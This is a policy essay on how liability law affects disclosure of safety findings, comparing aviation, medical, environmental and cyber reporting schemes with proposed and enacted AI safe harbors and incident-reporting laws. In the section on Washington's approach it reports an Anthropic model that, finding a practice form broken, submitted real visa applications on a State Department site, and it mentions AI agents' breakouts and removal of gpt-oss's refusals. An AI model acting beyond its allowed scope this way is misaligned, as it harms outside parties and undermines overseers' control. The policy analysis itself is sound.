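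Before the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies had no readily available way to share threat information with the government, according to *Implementation of CISA 2015*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The Act led to automated tools for sharing it. Participants shared about 12 million items through the Department of Homeland Security's main tool in 2020, 810,000 in 2022 and 10.3 million in 2024, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the department's inspector general. Much of the fall came after one federal agency stopped contributing. Most of the recovery came from one private company, which supplied 89 percent of the items open to all participants in 2024.

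The number of non-federal participants fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024. The Act was in force throughout, so its protection was not enough to keep them. The inspector general criticised the department for doing too little to recruit participants. These figures leave out companies that share directly with each other, so they may understate what the Act achieved.

The Act is in force as of early December 2026 but will expire on 11 December unless Congress renews it. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress restored it on 12 November, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. That extension ended on 30 January 2026. A renewal signed on 3 February lasted until September, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) reports, and another law, approved on 2 September, extended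 the Act to its current expiry date.

Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long extension because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech.

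The lapses and short renewals are a rough test of how much companies depend on the protection. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in information sharing without a long-term extension, though the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share. This is one expert's impression, the lapses were short, and companies may have expected Congress to restore the protection retroactively, as one Senate bill proposed.

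### Telling the injured patient

In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System started telling patients when its own investigation found that a medical error had harmed them, and offering them compensation. If it found no error, it explained why and defended itself vigorously. The program did not rely on a special legal privilege for these admissions, so it tests whether a hospital can afford the legal costs of candour without one.

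Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*, examined 1,131 claims made between July 1995 and September 2007. Their main results were:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month per 100,000 patient visits and hospital stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month per 100,000 patient visits and hospital stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
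| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average liability cost per $1,000 of operating revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |
| Average cost per lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

Lawsuits accounted for just over half of the fall in claims and about nine-tenths of the fall in costs. The rate of other claims fell from 4.90 to 3.77, but neither that change nor the change in their cost was statistically significant. The share of closed claims for which the hospital paid compensation fell from 50.5 to 42.8 percent. This could mean that better safety work left fewer people with good claims, that patients believed the hospital when it denied an error, or that the hospital did not disclose every error.

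The study had no comparison group, and claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. In 1994 the state had also made malpractice suits harder to bring. But the hospital's claim rate had been flat from 1995 to 2001, and its total costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39 percent below its actuaries' forecast. A 2018 study of four Massachusetts hospitals used comparison hospitals and found that similar programs did not make liability worse and improved some trends at some hospitals. This is good evidence that such candour need not be ruinous, but weaker evidence that it saves money.

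Michigan's staff also became more willing to report problems internally. They reported 2,660 incidents to the hospital's risk managers in fiscal year 2001 and 15,650 in 2008, even though they knew a report could lead to an admission of fault. Some of the increase may have had other causes, because reports had already risen from 360 to 2,622 in the two years before 2001. The hospital generally settled in its own name, so individual doctors had less to fear from an admission.

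The most important limitation for AI is that the hospital both disclosed its errors and offered money. Kachalia and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show what happens to a provider that discloses an error and offers nothing.

### Laws that protect an apology

State apology laws are a closer test of disclosure without compensation. They keep a doctor's apology out of a later malpractice trial, in the hope that patients who receive one will be less likely to sue. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, counted such laws in 39 states and the District of Columbia. Most protect only expressions of sympathy. According to *Evidence Shows Apology Laws Are Largely Ineffective*, a doctor who explicitly admits fault usually gets no protection.

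McMichael and colleagues obtained eight years of claims from an insurer that covered 90 percent of American doctors in one specialty. For doctors who regularly performed surgery, apology laws made no substantial difference to the chance of a claim or the average payment. Claims against the other doctors were 46 percent more likely to become lawsuits in states with apology laws (Advisory Board, 2019), and the average payment was also higher.

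The likely explanation is that some patients first learn of a mistake from the apology. A patient who wakes up from surgery with an unexpected injury already suspects a mistake, but one whose doctor missed a diagnosis may suspect nothing until the doctor apologises. The law keeps the apology from the jury, but the patient now has a reason to hire a lawyer, who can look for other evidence.

That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers could not see which doctors had apologised. Vanderbilt University's *Apology laws don't help doctors avoid malpractice payouts* (2017) notes this limitation in an earlier version of the study. By contrast, Ho and Liu found that malpractice payments were 13 percent lower in states with apology laws, according to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. But they used a federal database of cases in which someone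 had paid, so it cannot show whether more patients sued. The insurer's records are better evidence on that question, though they cover only one specialty.

A published AI safety finding could, like an apology, alert an injured person to a possible lawsuit. A hospital patient who knows only that hackers caused the outage may never think of suing an AI developer. If investigators identify gpt-oss as the attacker's tool, OpenAI's study gives the patient's lawyer a starting point for a claim, even if a court would not let the jury see the study.

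### Factories that audit themselves

In 1993 Oregon became the first state to create a privilege for environmental audits, in which a company checks whether its own plants comply with environmental law. More than twenty states later passed audit laws that made the audit report privileged, gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they found and reported, or did both.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed audit privileges because they could hide evidence of violations. Its own policy, adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000, lets a company that finds a violation avoid most of the penalty by reporting it within 21 days and correcting it promptly. The company must still pay back any significant profit it made by breaking the rules. Repeat violations and those that cause serious actual harm do not qualify. The policy does not stop neighbours from suing or from using the disclosed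 facts in their lawsuits.

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used the policy to disclose violations at more than 2,700 facilities. But in a 2004 article, Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico concluded that the disclosed violations were typically more minor than those the EPA found itself, and often involved record-keeping.

A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no clear sign that plants in states with audit laws audited or disclosed more than plants elsewhere. In a 2008 study of the EPA policy, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that plants were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them, and if they had immunity for what they reported. They later found that plants that reported their own violations went on to comply better.

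Together, these studies suggest that immunity encourages self-reporting more than confidentiality does, and that companies are more likely to report a problem when they think an inspector might find it anyway. The comparison is imperfect because companies that choose to report themselves may already be more responsible than those that don't.

### A law that protected public statements

In the late 1990s, many computers stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Companies needed to know whether their suppliers' systems would work, but lawyers advised the suppliers to say little, since a statement that turned out to be wrong could lead to a lawsuit. Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act in October 1998 to encourage suppliers to share what they knew.

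The Act protected public statements as well as private ones. A company that published an inaccurate statement about its readiness was generally liable only if the plaintiff proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that the company knew the statement was false, intended to deceive, or was reckless about whether it was true. If the company labelled the statement a "Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure", a plaintiff generally could not use it in court to prove that its contents were true. The Act also relaxed antitrust law so that competitors could share solutions.

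The Act had substantial exclusions. It did not protect companies from suits by regulators, and it did not cover statements in securities filings or, generally, claims made to consumers while selling them something. A company was still liable if its product failed, although another law in 1999 limited those suits. The Act protected statements only if they were made before mid-July 2001.

Nobody appears to have measured how much more companies disclosed because of the Act. Measuring this would be difficult because every company faced the same approaching deadline, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had told public companies in August 1998 to describe their readiness. The small number of serious failures in January 2000 reflects an enormous repair effort and cannot be credited to the Act.

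A rule with the same wording would leave a large gap in protection for AI developers. Although it would stop the hospital patient from using OpenAI's study to prove that attackers can disable the model's refusals, it might still let the patient use the study to show that OpenAI had notice of the danger, since a statement can prove notice whether or not it is true. That use is the more serious one for a developer worried about foreseeability.

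### How the designs compare

The main differences are in who receives the report and what the reporter is protected from:

| Scheme | Who reports, and to whom | Protection | Main exclusions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA aviation reports | Aviation workers to NASA | Anonymity; FAA waives many penalties | Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations | Over two million reports; effect on accidents unknown |
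| Patient safety act | Hospitals and doctors to listed organisations | Privilege in court | Medical records; separately kept documents | 59% of hospitals took part; effect on errors unclear |
| 2015 cyber law | Companies to government and each other | No liability for sharing | Liability for the underlying weakness | Outside participants in the main tool fell from 252 to 87 |
| Michigan program | Hospital to injured patients | None; hospital offers payment | Cases where the hospital finds no error | Lawsuit rate fell by about two-thirds; no control group |
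| Apology laws | Doctors to patients | Apology stays out of trial | Usually admissions of fault | More lawsuits against non-surgeons |
| State audit laws | Companies to themselves or state regulators | Privilege, immunity or both | Varies by state | Little sign of more auditing; immunity linked to more reporting |
| EPA audit policy | Companies to the EPA | Reduced penalties | Repeat violations, serious harm | Thousands of disclosures, many of them minor |
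| Year 2000 act | Companies to the public | Limits on liability and on use in court | Regulators' suits, securities filings | No good measurement |

The strongest results in the table come from very different designs. NASA offers anonymity, while Michigan tells the injured person everything and pays. In both systems, reporters know what will happen after they report. Hospitals that rely on the Patient Safety Act cannot be as sure, because the outcome can depend on which state they are in and why they wrote the document.

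None of these results shows that protecting public disclosure of safety findings makes companies publish more. Michigan's disclosures went to its patients rather than to the public, and the year 2000 law was never properly tested.

### A confidential report instead of a paper

A confidential report can still prevent harm if the body that receives it warns the right people, which makes it more useful than a privileged review that stays inside the company. In the earlier invented example, the average harm to victims was $10 million, and a developer that never studied the weakness expected to pay $4.0 million of it. Suppose a new law lets the developer send a bad result to a trusted body and keeps both the report and the underlying tests out of court. The body warns hospitals and other developers, which cuts the chance of an injury from 2 percent to 1.5 percent.

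The expected harm falls to $7.5 million. The injured still have a 40 percent chance of winning with outside evidence, so the developer expects to pay

$7.5 million × 0.4 = $3.0 million.

Running the test and reporting it now costs the developer less than not testing. Victims are also better off, bearing $4.5 million in uncompensated harm instead of the $6.0 million they would bear without the test.

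But if the developer would have published the finding anyway, with the same effect on injuries, then without the new law it would have expected to pay $4.5 million, and victims would have borne only $3.0 million. In that case the law only moves $1.5 million of the loss from the developer to the victims. Protection is worth having when it produces tests or warnings that would not otherwise exist. AI developers have published embarrassing findings without protection, which suggests that it will not always produce new ones.

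One advantage of confidential reporting over publication is that it can tell other developers about findings on safeguard removal without informing attackers. But it is a poor way to warn everyone who might be attacked, because a body that warned every hospital in the country, for example, could not expect the warning to stay secret. Researchers outside the scheme also could not check whether the finding was right.

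### Few developers and victims who are strangers

NASA can make a pilot's safety report anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, and many make similar mistakes. But only a few companies build the most capable AI models. A report that describes an unusual model in enough detail to be useful will often identify its developer, so a reporting scheme for AI would have to rely more on legal protection than on removing names.

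Having so few developers also makes it easier to share warnings. The TWA crew died partly because a warning stayed inside another airline. If one developer discovers a weakness that its rivals' models probably share, a neutral body could tell all of them within a day. That body could also get to know each company well enough to notice if one stopped reporting.

The rarity of the worst AI harms is a bigger problem. Michigan handled around 90 claims a year, so its managers could see within a few years whether candour was saving money. A developer might go a decade without a disaster and then face a single claim larger than everything it had saved. Experience would teach it very little about whether disclosure pays. Reports of accidents would also be too few to learn much from, so an AI scheme would need to collect near misses and test results, as NASA and the patient safety organisations do.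 (Proposals for reporting AI incidents are a matter for the next section.)

Michigan's approach also depended on the hospital knowing whom to tell. The hospital had treated the patient, held the records and could offer money soon after the injury. OpenAI has no relationship with the patient in the hospital attack and may never learn that its model was involved. It also can't make an offer before the attack, when nobody has identified the victim. The approach would suit a chatbot company better, since it can contact a user whom its product has harmed.

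Protecting safety analyses would also disadvantage a stranger harmed by an AI model more than it disadvantages a hospital's patient. The patient safety act leaves medical records available, and government investigators publish the facts of a plane crash even if pilots' reports stay confidential. But when someone runs an altered model on their own machine, there may be no usage records, and the developer's tests may be the best evidence the victim can get. This is another reason for any AI privilege to require separate disclosure of the basic test results.

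Other conditions should transfer easily. The FAA's ten-day and the EPA's 21-day reporting deadlines stop people from waiting to see whether anyone finds out, and an AI scheme could set a similar deadline. It could also refuse protection to a developer that deliberately broke the rules or kept reporting the same weakness without fixing it. For open-weight models, though, a fix would have to mean changing the next release or warning likely targets.

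The EPA's experience also suggests that protected reporting works best when someone else might find the problem. Outside researchers can find problems in open-weight models, but without inspections, the developer of a closed model could use a reporting scheme mainly to disclose minor ones.

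## Safe harbors for AI safety research and disclosure

A safe harbor protects someone from stated legal consequences if they meet stated conditions. The United States does not yet have an AI counterpart to NASA's aviation reporting system, but researchers, companies and legislators have proposed many narrower protections since 2024, and a few are now in use. Some protect outside researchers from the developer whose model they test. Others protect developers from regulators, and a few would protect developers from claims by injured people, such as the hospital patient.

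### What outside researchers risk

Anyone who tests ChatGPT or Claude needs an account, and the developer's terms of service control what an account holder may do. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most of the sensitive flaws in their models. A researcher who checks whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon can break the same rule as a criminal who wants to make one. Companies had already suspended some researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspension can also end the researcher's other projects that depend on the same access. The company could also sue for breach of contract, though closing an account is much cheaper.

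The main American law on computer misuse is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation and lets the owner sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to access information do not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The ruling makes it harder to treat a breach of terms of service as hacking. A researcher who gets around a technical barrier, or opens a new account after a ban, still risks liability.

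The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing. It also concerns security flaws, and a researcher who shows that a chatbot encourages self-harm may not have found one. A defence that the British government has proposed for its computer-misuse law would also be narrow, covering only 300 of the country's 69,600 researchers, according to Disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the law of security research.

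Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions, one of which covers good-faith security research. In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against a new exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models, largely because the researchers' difficulties came from terms of service and account bans, which an exemption would not change. Petitions for the next round closed on 24 August 2026, and researchers do not yet know what the new exemptions will cover.

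A researcher who has dealt with all of these can still face legal action under other laws. In July 2026, a federal judge ordered published research on attacking iPhones to be deleted because it revealed trade secrets, according to another issue of *Policy Pulse*.

Open weights remove much of this exposure. A researcher can run gpt-oss on a private machine, where OpenAI has no account to close, and the model's licence lets anyone alter it. Researchers can therefore repeat OpenAI's study without the company's permission. Outsiders have the fewest other ways to learn about a weakness in a closed model, so legal protection matters most for tests of those models.

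### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not take legal action over good-faith research that followed its vulnerability disclosure policy (its rules for testing systems and reporting flaws). Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Longpre and colleagues adapted the Justice Department's definition of good faith, which requires tests designed to avoid harm and findings used mainly to improve security or safety. They extended it to any behaviour that a company's usage policy normally forbids.

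Criminals could abuse these protections by claiming to be researchers. This is not much of a problem for the legal promise, because a court can check afterwards whether someone met the conditions. It is a bigger problem for the promise about accounts, since a criminal could do damage before anyone checks. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies either let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who gets protected access or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Vetting would make misuse less likely, but it could also favour people with well-known employers. The group had already complained that admission to companies' own access programs seemed to depend on knowing somebody inside.

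The authors' evidence of a chilling effect came from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues who test AI models. Some researchers waited for others to go first, or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. Some had reason to study milder problems, such as harmful text rather than more disturbing images. The authors wanted better access for themselves and did not count how often this happened. But they were describing their own field, so their account is good evidence that the fear exists.

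A developer also has a liability reason to refuse these promises, even to researchers it trusts. In the earlier invented example, a developer that never studied the weakness expected to pay $4.0 million, but $6.0 million once others had documented it. Letting researchers in would therefore increase what such a developer expects to pay for not studying the weakness itself. That is good for the public, but it may make companies with the most to hide the least willing to join a voluntary scheme.

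### What has changed for researchers since

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting software flaws, published a voluntary safe harbor for AI research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* says it covers research on safety and other unexpected AI behaviour as well as security. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to sue over it, and to make limited exceptions to its terms of service. The commitment applies only to systems the company owns or controls. The framework is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal.

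Legislators have done less to create safe harbors. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no safe harbor for AI-assisted security research in the ten state frontier AI bills it examined. The bills regulate developers, so they do not make the research illegal. But a Michigan bill would require large developers to treat a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk, and developers trying to stop such attacks may also block researchers who use their models to look for flaws.

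Reporting a flaw has become easier, at least in principle. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Three of the systems allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight shared information across organisations. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

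The team built an open-source form, also called FLARE-AI, whose questions depend on the kind of flaw being reported. The reporter can then send one standard report to several developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases, or download it and send it privately. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the form. It also gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, which only one of the 12 existing systems did. A reporter can commit a crime by keeping or sending such material, even as evidence.

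A reporting form cannot stop anyone from suing the person who fills it in, and its legal effect falls mainly on the recipients. A report that reaches five developers on the same day gives each a dated warning. If one of them ignores it, an injured person can use the report as better evidence of actual knowledge than a published paper, which the developer might never have read.

Government versions of this idea are still proposals. An amendment to H.R. 9333, published by the House Science Committee, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up voluntary reporting of AI flaws and a national database of them. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary hub for AI incidents, modelled partly on NASA's confidential aviation reports. A publicly searchable database would help plaintiffs' lawyers much more than a confidential one, so developers will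 care a great deal about which kind Congress chooses.

### Immunity for developers that publish reports

Illinois considered one of the broadest protections for developers. Senate Bill 3444 would have shielded the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published reports on safety, security and transparency. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to result from a weapon of mass destruction made with the model's help, or from conduct by the model that would be a crime if a person did it.

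OpenAI supported the bill in the spring of 2026 as a way to reduce serious risks without holding back useful technology, but later disavowed it. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that a transparency law should not excuse developers from all liability. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a rival bill, SB 315, into law on 6 July. It requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to undergo outside audits, which no other state had required.

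Because SB 3444 covered only disasters, it would have had the strange result that a single injured patient could sue a developer for negligence, but a hundred patients injured in the same event might not be able to. Its condition was also easier to meet than it sounds, because a company can publish a report without looking very hard for risks.

Suppose that in the invented example, where the average harm is $10 million, the immunity covered every injury and victims could recover only by proving recklessness. Suppose also that they could prove it 10 percent of the time against a developer that had published a candid finding, and 2 percent of the time against one that had run no serious test and published a bland report. The candid developer would pay an average of $1.0 million, down from $6.0 million without immunity, but the developer with the bland report would pay only $0.2 million.

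The immunity could leave victims worse off financially even if it produced a candid finding that would not otherwise exist. If that finding cut the chance of injury from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, the average harm would fall to $7.5 million. The developer would pay a tenth of that, leaving victims with $6.75 million in uncompensated losses. If the developer had never tested and the ordinary law applied, victims would have borne $6.0 million. More people would have been hurt in that case, so the comparison does not settle which law is better. But publication would have to cut injuries by about a third for victims as a group to break even relative to the ordinary law without testing.

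The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 but Congress has not passed, would create a narrower safe harbor for AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use to serve their clients. A developer would generally be immune from civil suits over the model's errors if it published a model card and the design instructions that govern how the model behaves, told professionals about the model's known limits and failures, and updated this material soon after finding a new failure. A developer that acted recklessly or fraudulently would lose the immunity.

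This is a better bargain than the Illinois bill because the information goes to somebody who can act on it. A doctor who knows that a model misreads certain scans can check those scans. The objection is that the doctor then pays for an error that only the developer could have prevented, or the patient does if the doctor was not careless.

Other members of Congress want to increase developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people bring product liability claims in federal court. The CLAIM Act also aims to increase liability. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary government testing with a mandatory National Security Agency review, backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Some senators, however, have proposed limiting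 technology companies' liability and states' power to enforce the law against them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, opposes these limits in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, arguing that the spread of AI has made data security more frightening and that this is a poor time to weaken liability or state enforcement.

### Defences for companies that test themselves

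The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing, including red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm). An internal review also qualifies if the company substantially complies with a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The Act forbids people to develop or deploy AI for certain purposes, such as deliberately encouraging someone to commit a crime. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

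Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which legislators have since postponed and amended, originally took a similar approach. It required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and other important matters. A company had a defence if it found a violation through red teaming, feedback or internal review, corrected it, and otherwise followed a recognised framework for managing AI risk. A company that found a violation but did not correct it could not use this defence.

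Compared with immunity for published reports, these defences more directly address a company's incentive to avoid looking for dangers. The company gains nothing by publishing a polished report, and it need not tell the public anything. However, the defences apply only to violations of the statute that contains them, so they do not reduce a company's liability in a negligence suit, where a plaintiff can still use the same test to prove that the company knew of a danger. The Texas Act also mostly forbids intentional wrongdoing, so a developer that learns through testing that its model is unexpectedly dangerous has probably not broken it in the first place.

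Some supporters of outside testing also want legal protection for it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal for independent audits of AI companies led by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, calls for such protection, as did a September 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling. An auditor's report gives a developer actual knowledge of a danger, just as the developer's own study does. But where audits are mandatory, as they now are for large developers in Illinois, a developer cannot avoid that knowledge by refusing the audit. The argument for protection is then about how frankly auditors write, and the cybersecurity interviews described earlier suggest that lawyers would influence that substantially.

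### Confidential reports to state governments

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers covered by the law must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state does not have to release the incident reports or the summaries under its public-records law.

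This confidentiality keeps a report from journalists, rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers who have not yet filed suit. It is not a privilege, so once a lawsuit reaches discovery, the other side can ask for the developer's own copy and the tests behind it. The protection therefore matters most before discovery, because a victim who never learns that a report exists may not sue.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and, for each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety or cybersecurity. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not give developers immunity for honest warnings to the public.

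New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it combines published safety plans with incident reports that the state keeps confidential, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report. Injured people cannot sue over violations of the act, though they can still bring an ordinary negligence claim. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Industry critics complained that separate state laws would leave companies with many inconsistent duties, and the different deadlines in California and New York support that complaint.

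The larger problem has been that serious events fall outside the definitions of reportable incidents. California officials said that the July attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the attack shows a need for better information-sharing requirements.

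OpenAI notified the European authorities about the attack, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. It also notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that rogue agents had attacked, and AI firms' own announcements. Legal protection for mandatory reports does little good where the law does not require a report.

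### Washington's change of approach

In the autumn of 2026 the federal government first threatened AI companies that failed to report incidents, then reportedly moved towards leniency for companies that reported them. The change began with an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that when the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

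Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October and published a report the next day that described this and other incidents without naming the affected systems. The White House's AI task force, which calls itself the Super Intelligence Force, responded that companies have a national security obligation to disclose and remedy such incidents. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays an Axios report that the task force named no penalties or means of enforcement.

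The task force's leaders responded severely even though Anthropic had reported itself, warning that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put the defence official Emil Michael in charge of building a reporting system for AI developers. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The next day, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary advice on preparing for and responding to incidents. A duty that rests only on a press statement may still influence companies that want government contracts or goodwill, but a court would need a statute or regulation to enforce it.

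According to an anonymous official cited by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), task force officials advised federal agencies at a closed meeting on 12 November to relax their enforcement policies so that AI companies would report serious incidents. The official said the agencies' usual standards for acting on cybersecurity incidents might be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing important information. Agencies were to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer.

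Other accounts of the same proposal describe different beneficiaries. The relief was for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, according to a newsletter by the think tank CSIS that Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Agencies would give at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily reported weaknesses and incidents in good faith. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) describes a still narrower statement by an administration spokesperson, which mentions ways for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks "without fear of legal consequences". The statement mentions AI developers in connection with national standards for reporting safety incidents, not relief from liability.

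The official statement deserves more weight than one anonymous official's account, but both could be right if the task force discussed several kinds of relief. All three accounts concern government action, and none mentions private lawsuits. This matters for disclosure because a federal agency can decide not to fine a company but cannot cancel an injured person's claim under state law. Congress could cancel such claims by passing a statute that overrides state law, but a task force recommendation could not. State attorneys general could also continue their cases, which are a more pressing problem for OpenAI than most federal regulators are.

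Slow disclosure is one reason to try leniency. Reuters reports that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months afterward, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. The environmental schemes described earlier also suggest that immunity encourages reporting, but those regulators could inspect factories. Leniency gives a company much less reason to report an incident that agencies cannot easily discover.

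Liability questions also arise in Gold Eagle, a federal scheme in which agencies work with AI developers and infrastructure companies to fix software weaknesses that AI finds. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, by the law firm Wiley, advises companies to consider how the scheme handles liability and confidentiality. Faegre Drinker warned in September that the possible expiry of the 2015 cyber law could change the risk of taking part. That law may help a developer that reports a flaw in a hospital's software, but it may not cover reports of a weakness in a model's refusals.

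### The hospital case under each measure

None of these measures would clearly stop the injured patient from suing OpenAI or using the gpt-oss study as evidence. The table applies each one to that case, assuming that the bills had become law and ignoring that OpenAI released gpt-oss before any of the measures took effect.

| Measure | Does it cover public findings? | Does it block private suits? | Can victims still prove knowledge? | Does it reward thin reports? |
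|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher safe harbors | Yes, by outsiders | Only the developer's suits against researchers | Yes, more easily | No |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Yes | Yes, but only for the largest disasters | Yes, but only recklessness counts | Yes |
| RISE Act | Yes | Yes, for errors in professional use | Yes, but mainly to show recklessness or fraud | Less, because known failures must appear |
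| Texas testing defence | No need to publish | No | Yes | No, since it depends on finding a violation |
| California and New York reporting laws | Partly; incident reports stay confidential | No | Yes, through discovery | Somewhat |
| Task force's November proposal | Apparently only reports to government | No sign of it | Yes | Possibly |

SB 3444 would not cover the hospital case. One seriously injured patient is far below its threshold of 100, and a human hacker who uses a model to break into a hospital has neither built a weapon of mass destruction nor left the model to act by itself. The RISE Act would not cover it because the attacker was not a professional serving a client. Neither bill was written to protect developers against misuse of open weights, though a developer that read only the headlines about them might think otherwise.

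The California law probably wouldn't cover it either. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to OpenAI's model card, training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Even running at full speed, the chips would have performed far fewer operations than that in this time. A threshold based on computing power doesn't suit this risk well, because small models can be dangerous once someone has removed their safeguards, particularly if they have learned from larger ones.

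Hospitals are critical infrastructure, so on Reuters' account the relief in the November proposal might go to the hospital rather than to OpenAI. The hospital could then report the attack without worrying that a regulator would punish it for weak security. If its report identified the attacker's tool, the patient would learn which developer to sue. Encouraging victims to report attacks could therefore do more to expose a model's role than encouraging developers to disclose misuse, since the developer of an open-weight model may not know that anyone has misused it.

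Measures that do not change the rules for private suits let the patient use all the evidence, but they leave the disclosure penalty almost unchanged. In the invented example, publishing still costs the company $6.0 million, and never studying the weakness still costs it $4.0 million. Such measures can change the company's decision only by penalizing silence or ignorance. A state fine for failing to test would have to cost the company more than $2.0 million on average to make publishing cheaper than not studying the weakness. On those figures, a $1 million fine for violating SB 53 would not be enough even if it were certain, although bad publicity and an investigation might make up the difference.

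Measures that do block private suits must define an adequate report so that thin ones don't qualify. For open-weight models, a legislature could require a developer to say whether it had tried to remove the safeguards before release, how often the altered model then complied with dangerous requests, and how its abilities compared with those of models already available. OpenAI published much of this for gpt-oss without explaining how an attacker could repeat the work. An outside auditor could check that the developer had made a serious attempt to remove the safeguards, because a weak test would make the model look safer than it is.

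Even that list would not settle whether the developer should have released the weights. If a good report gave a developer immunity, it could measure a serious danger accurately, publish the result and release the model anyway, and the patient could recover damages only by proving recklessness. A presumption that the developer had tested with reasonable care would be a more limited reward. The patient could still use the report to argue that a careful company would have kept those weights private.
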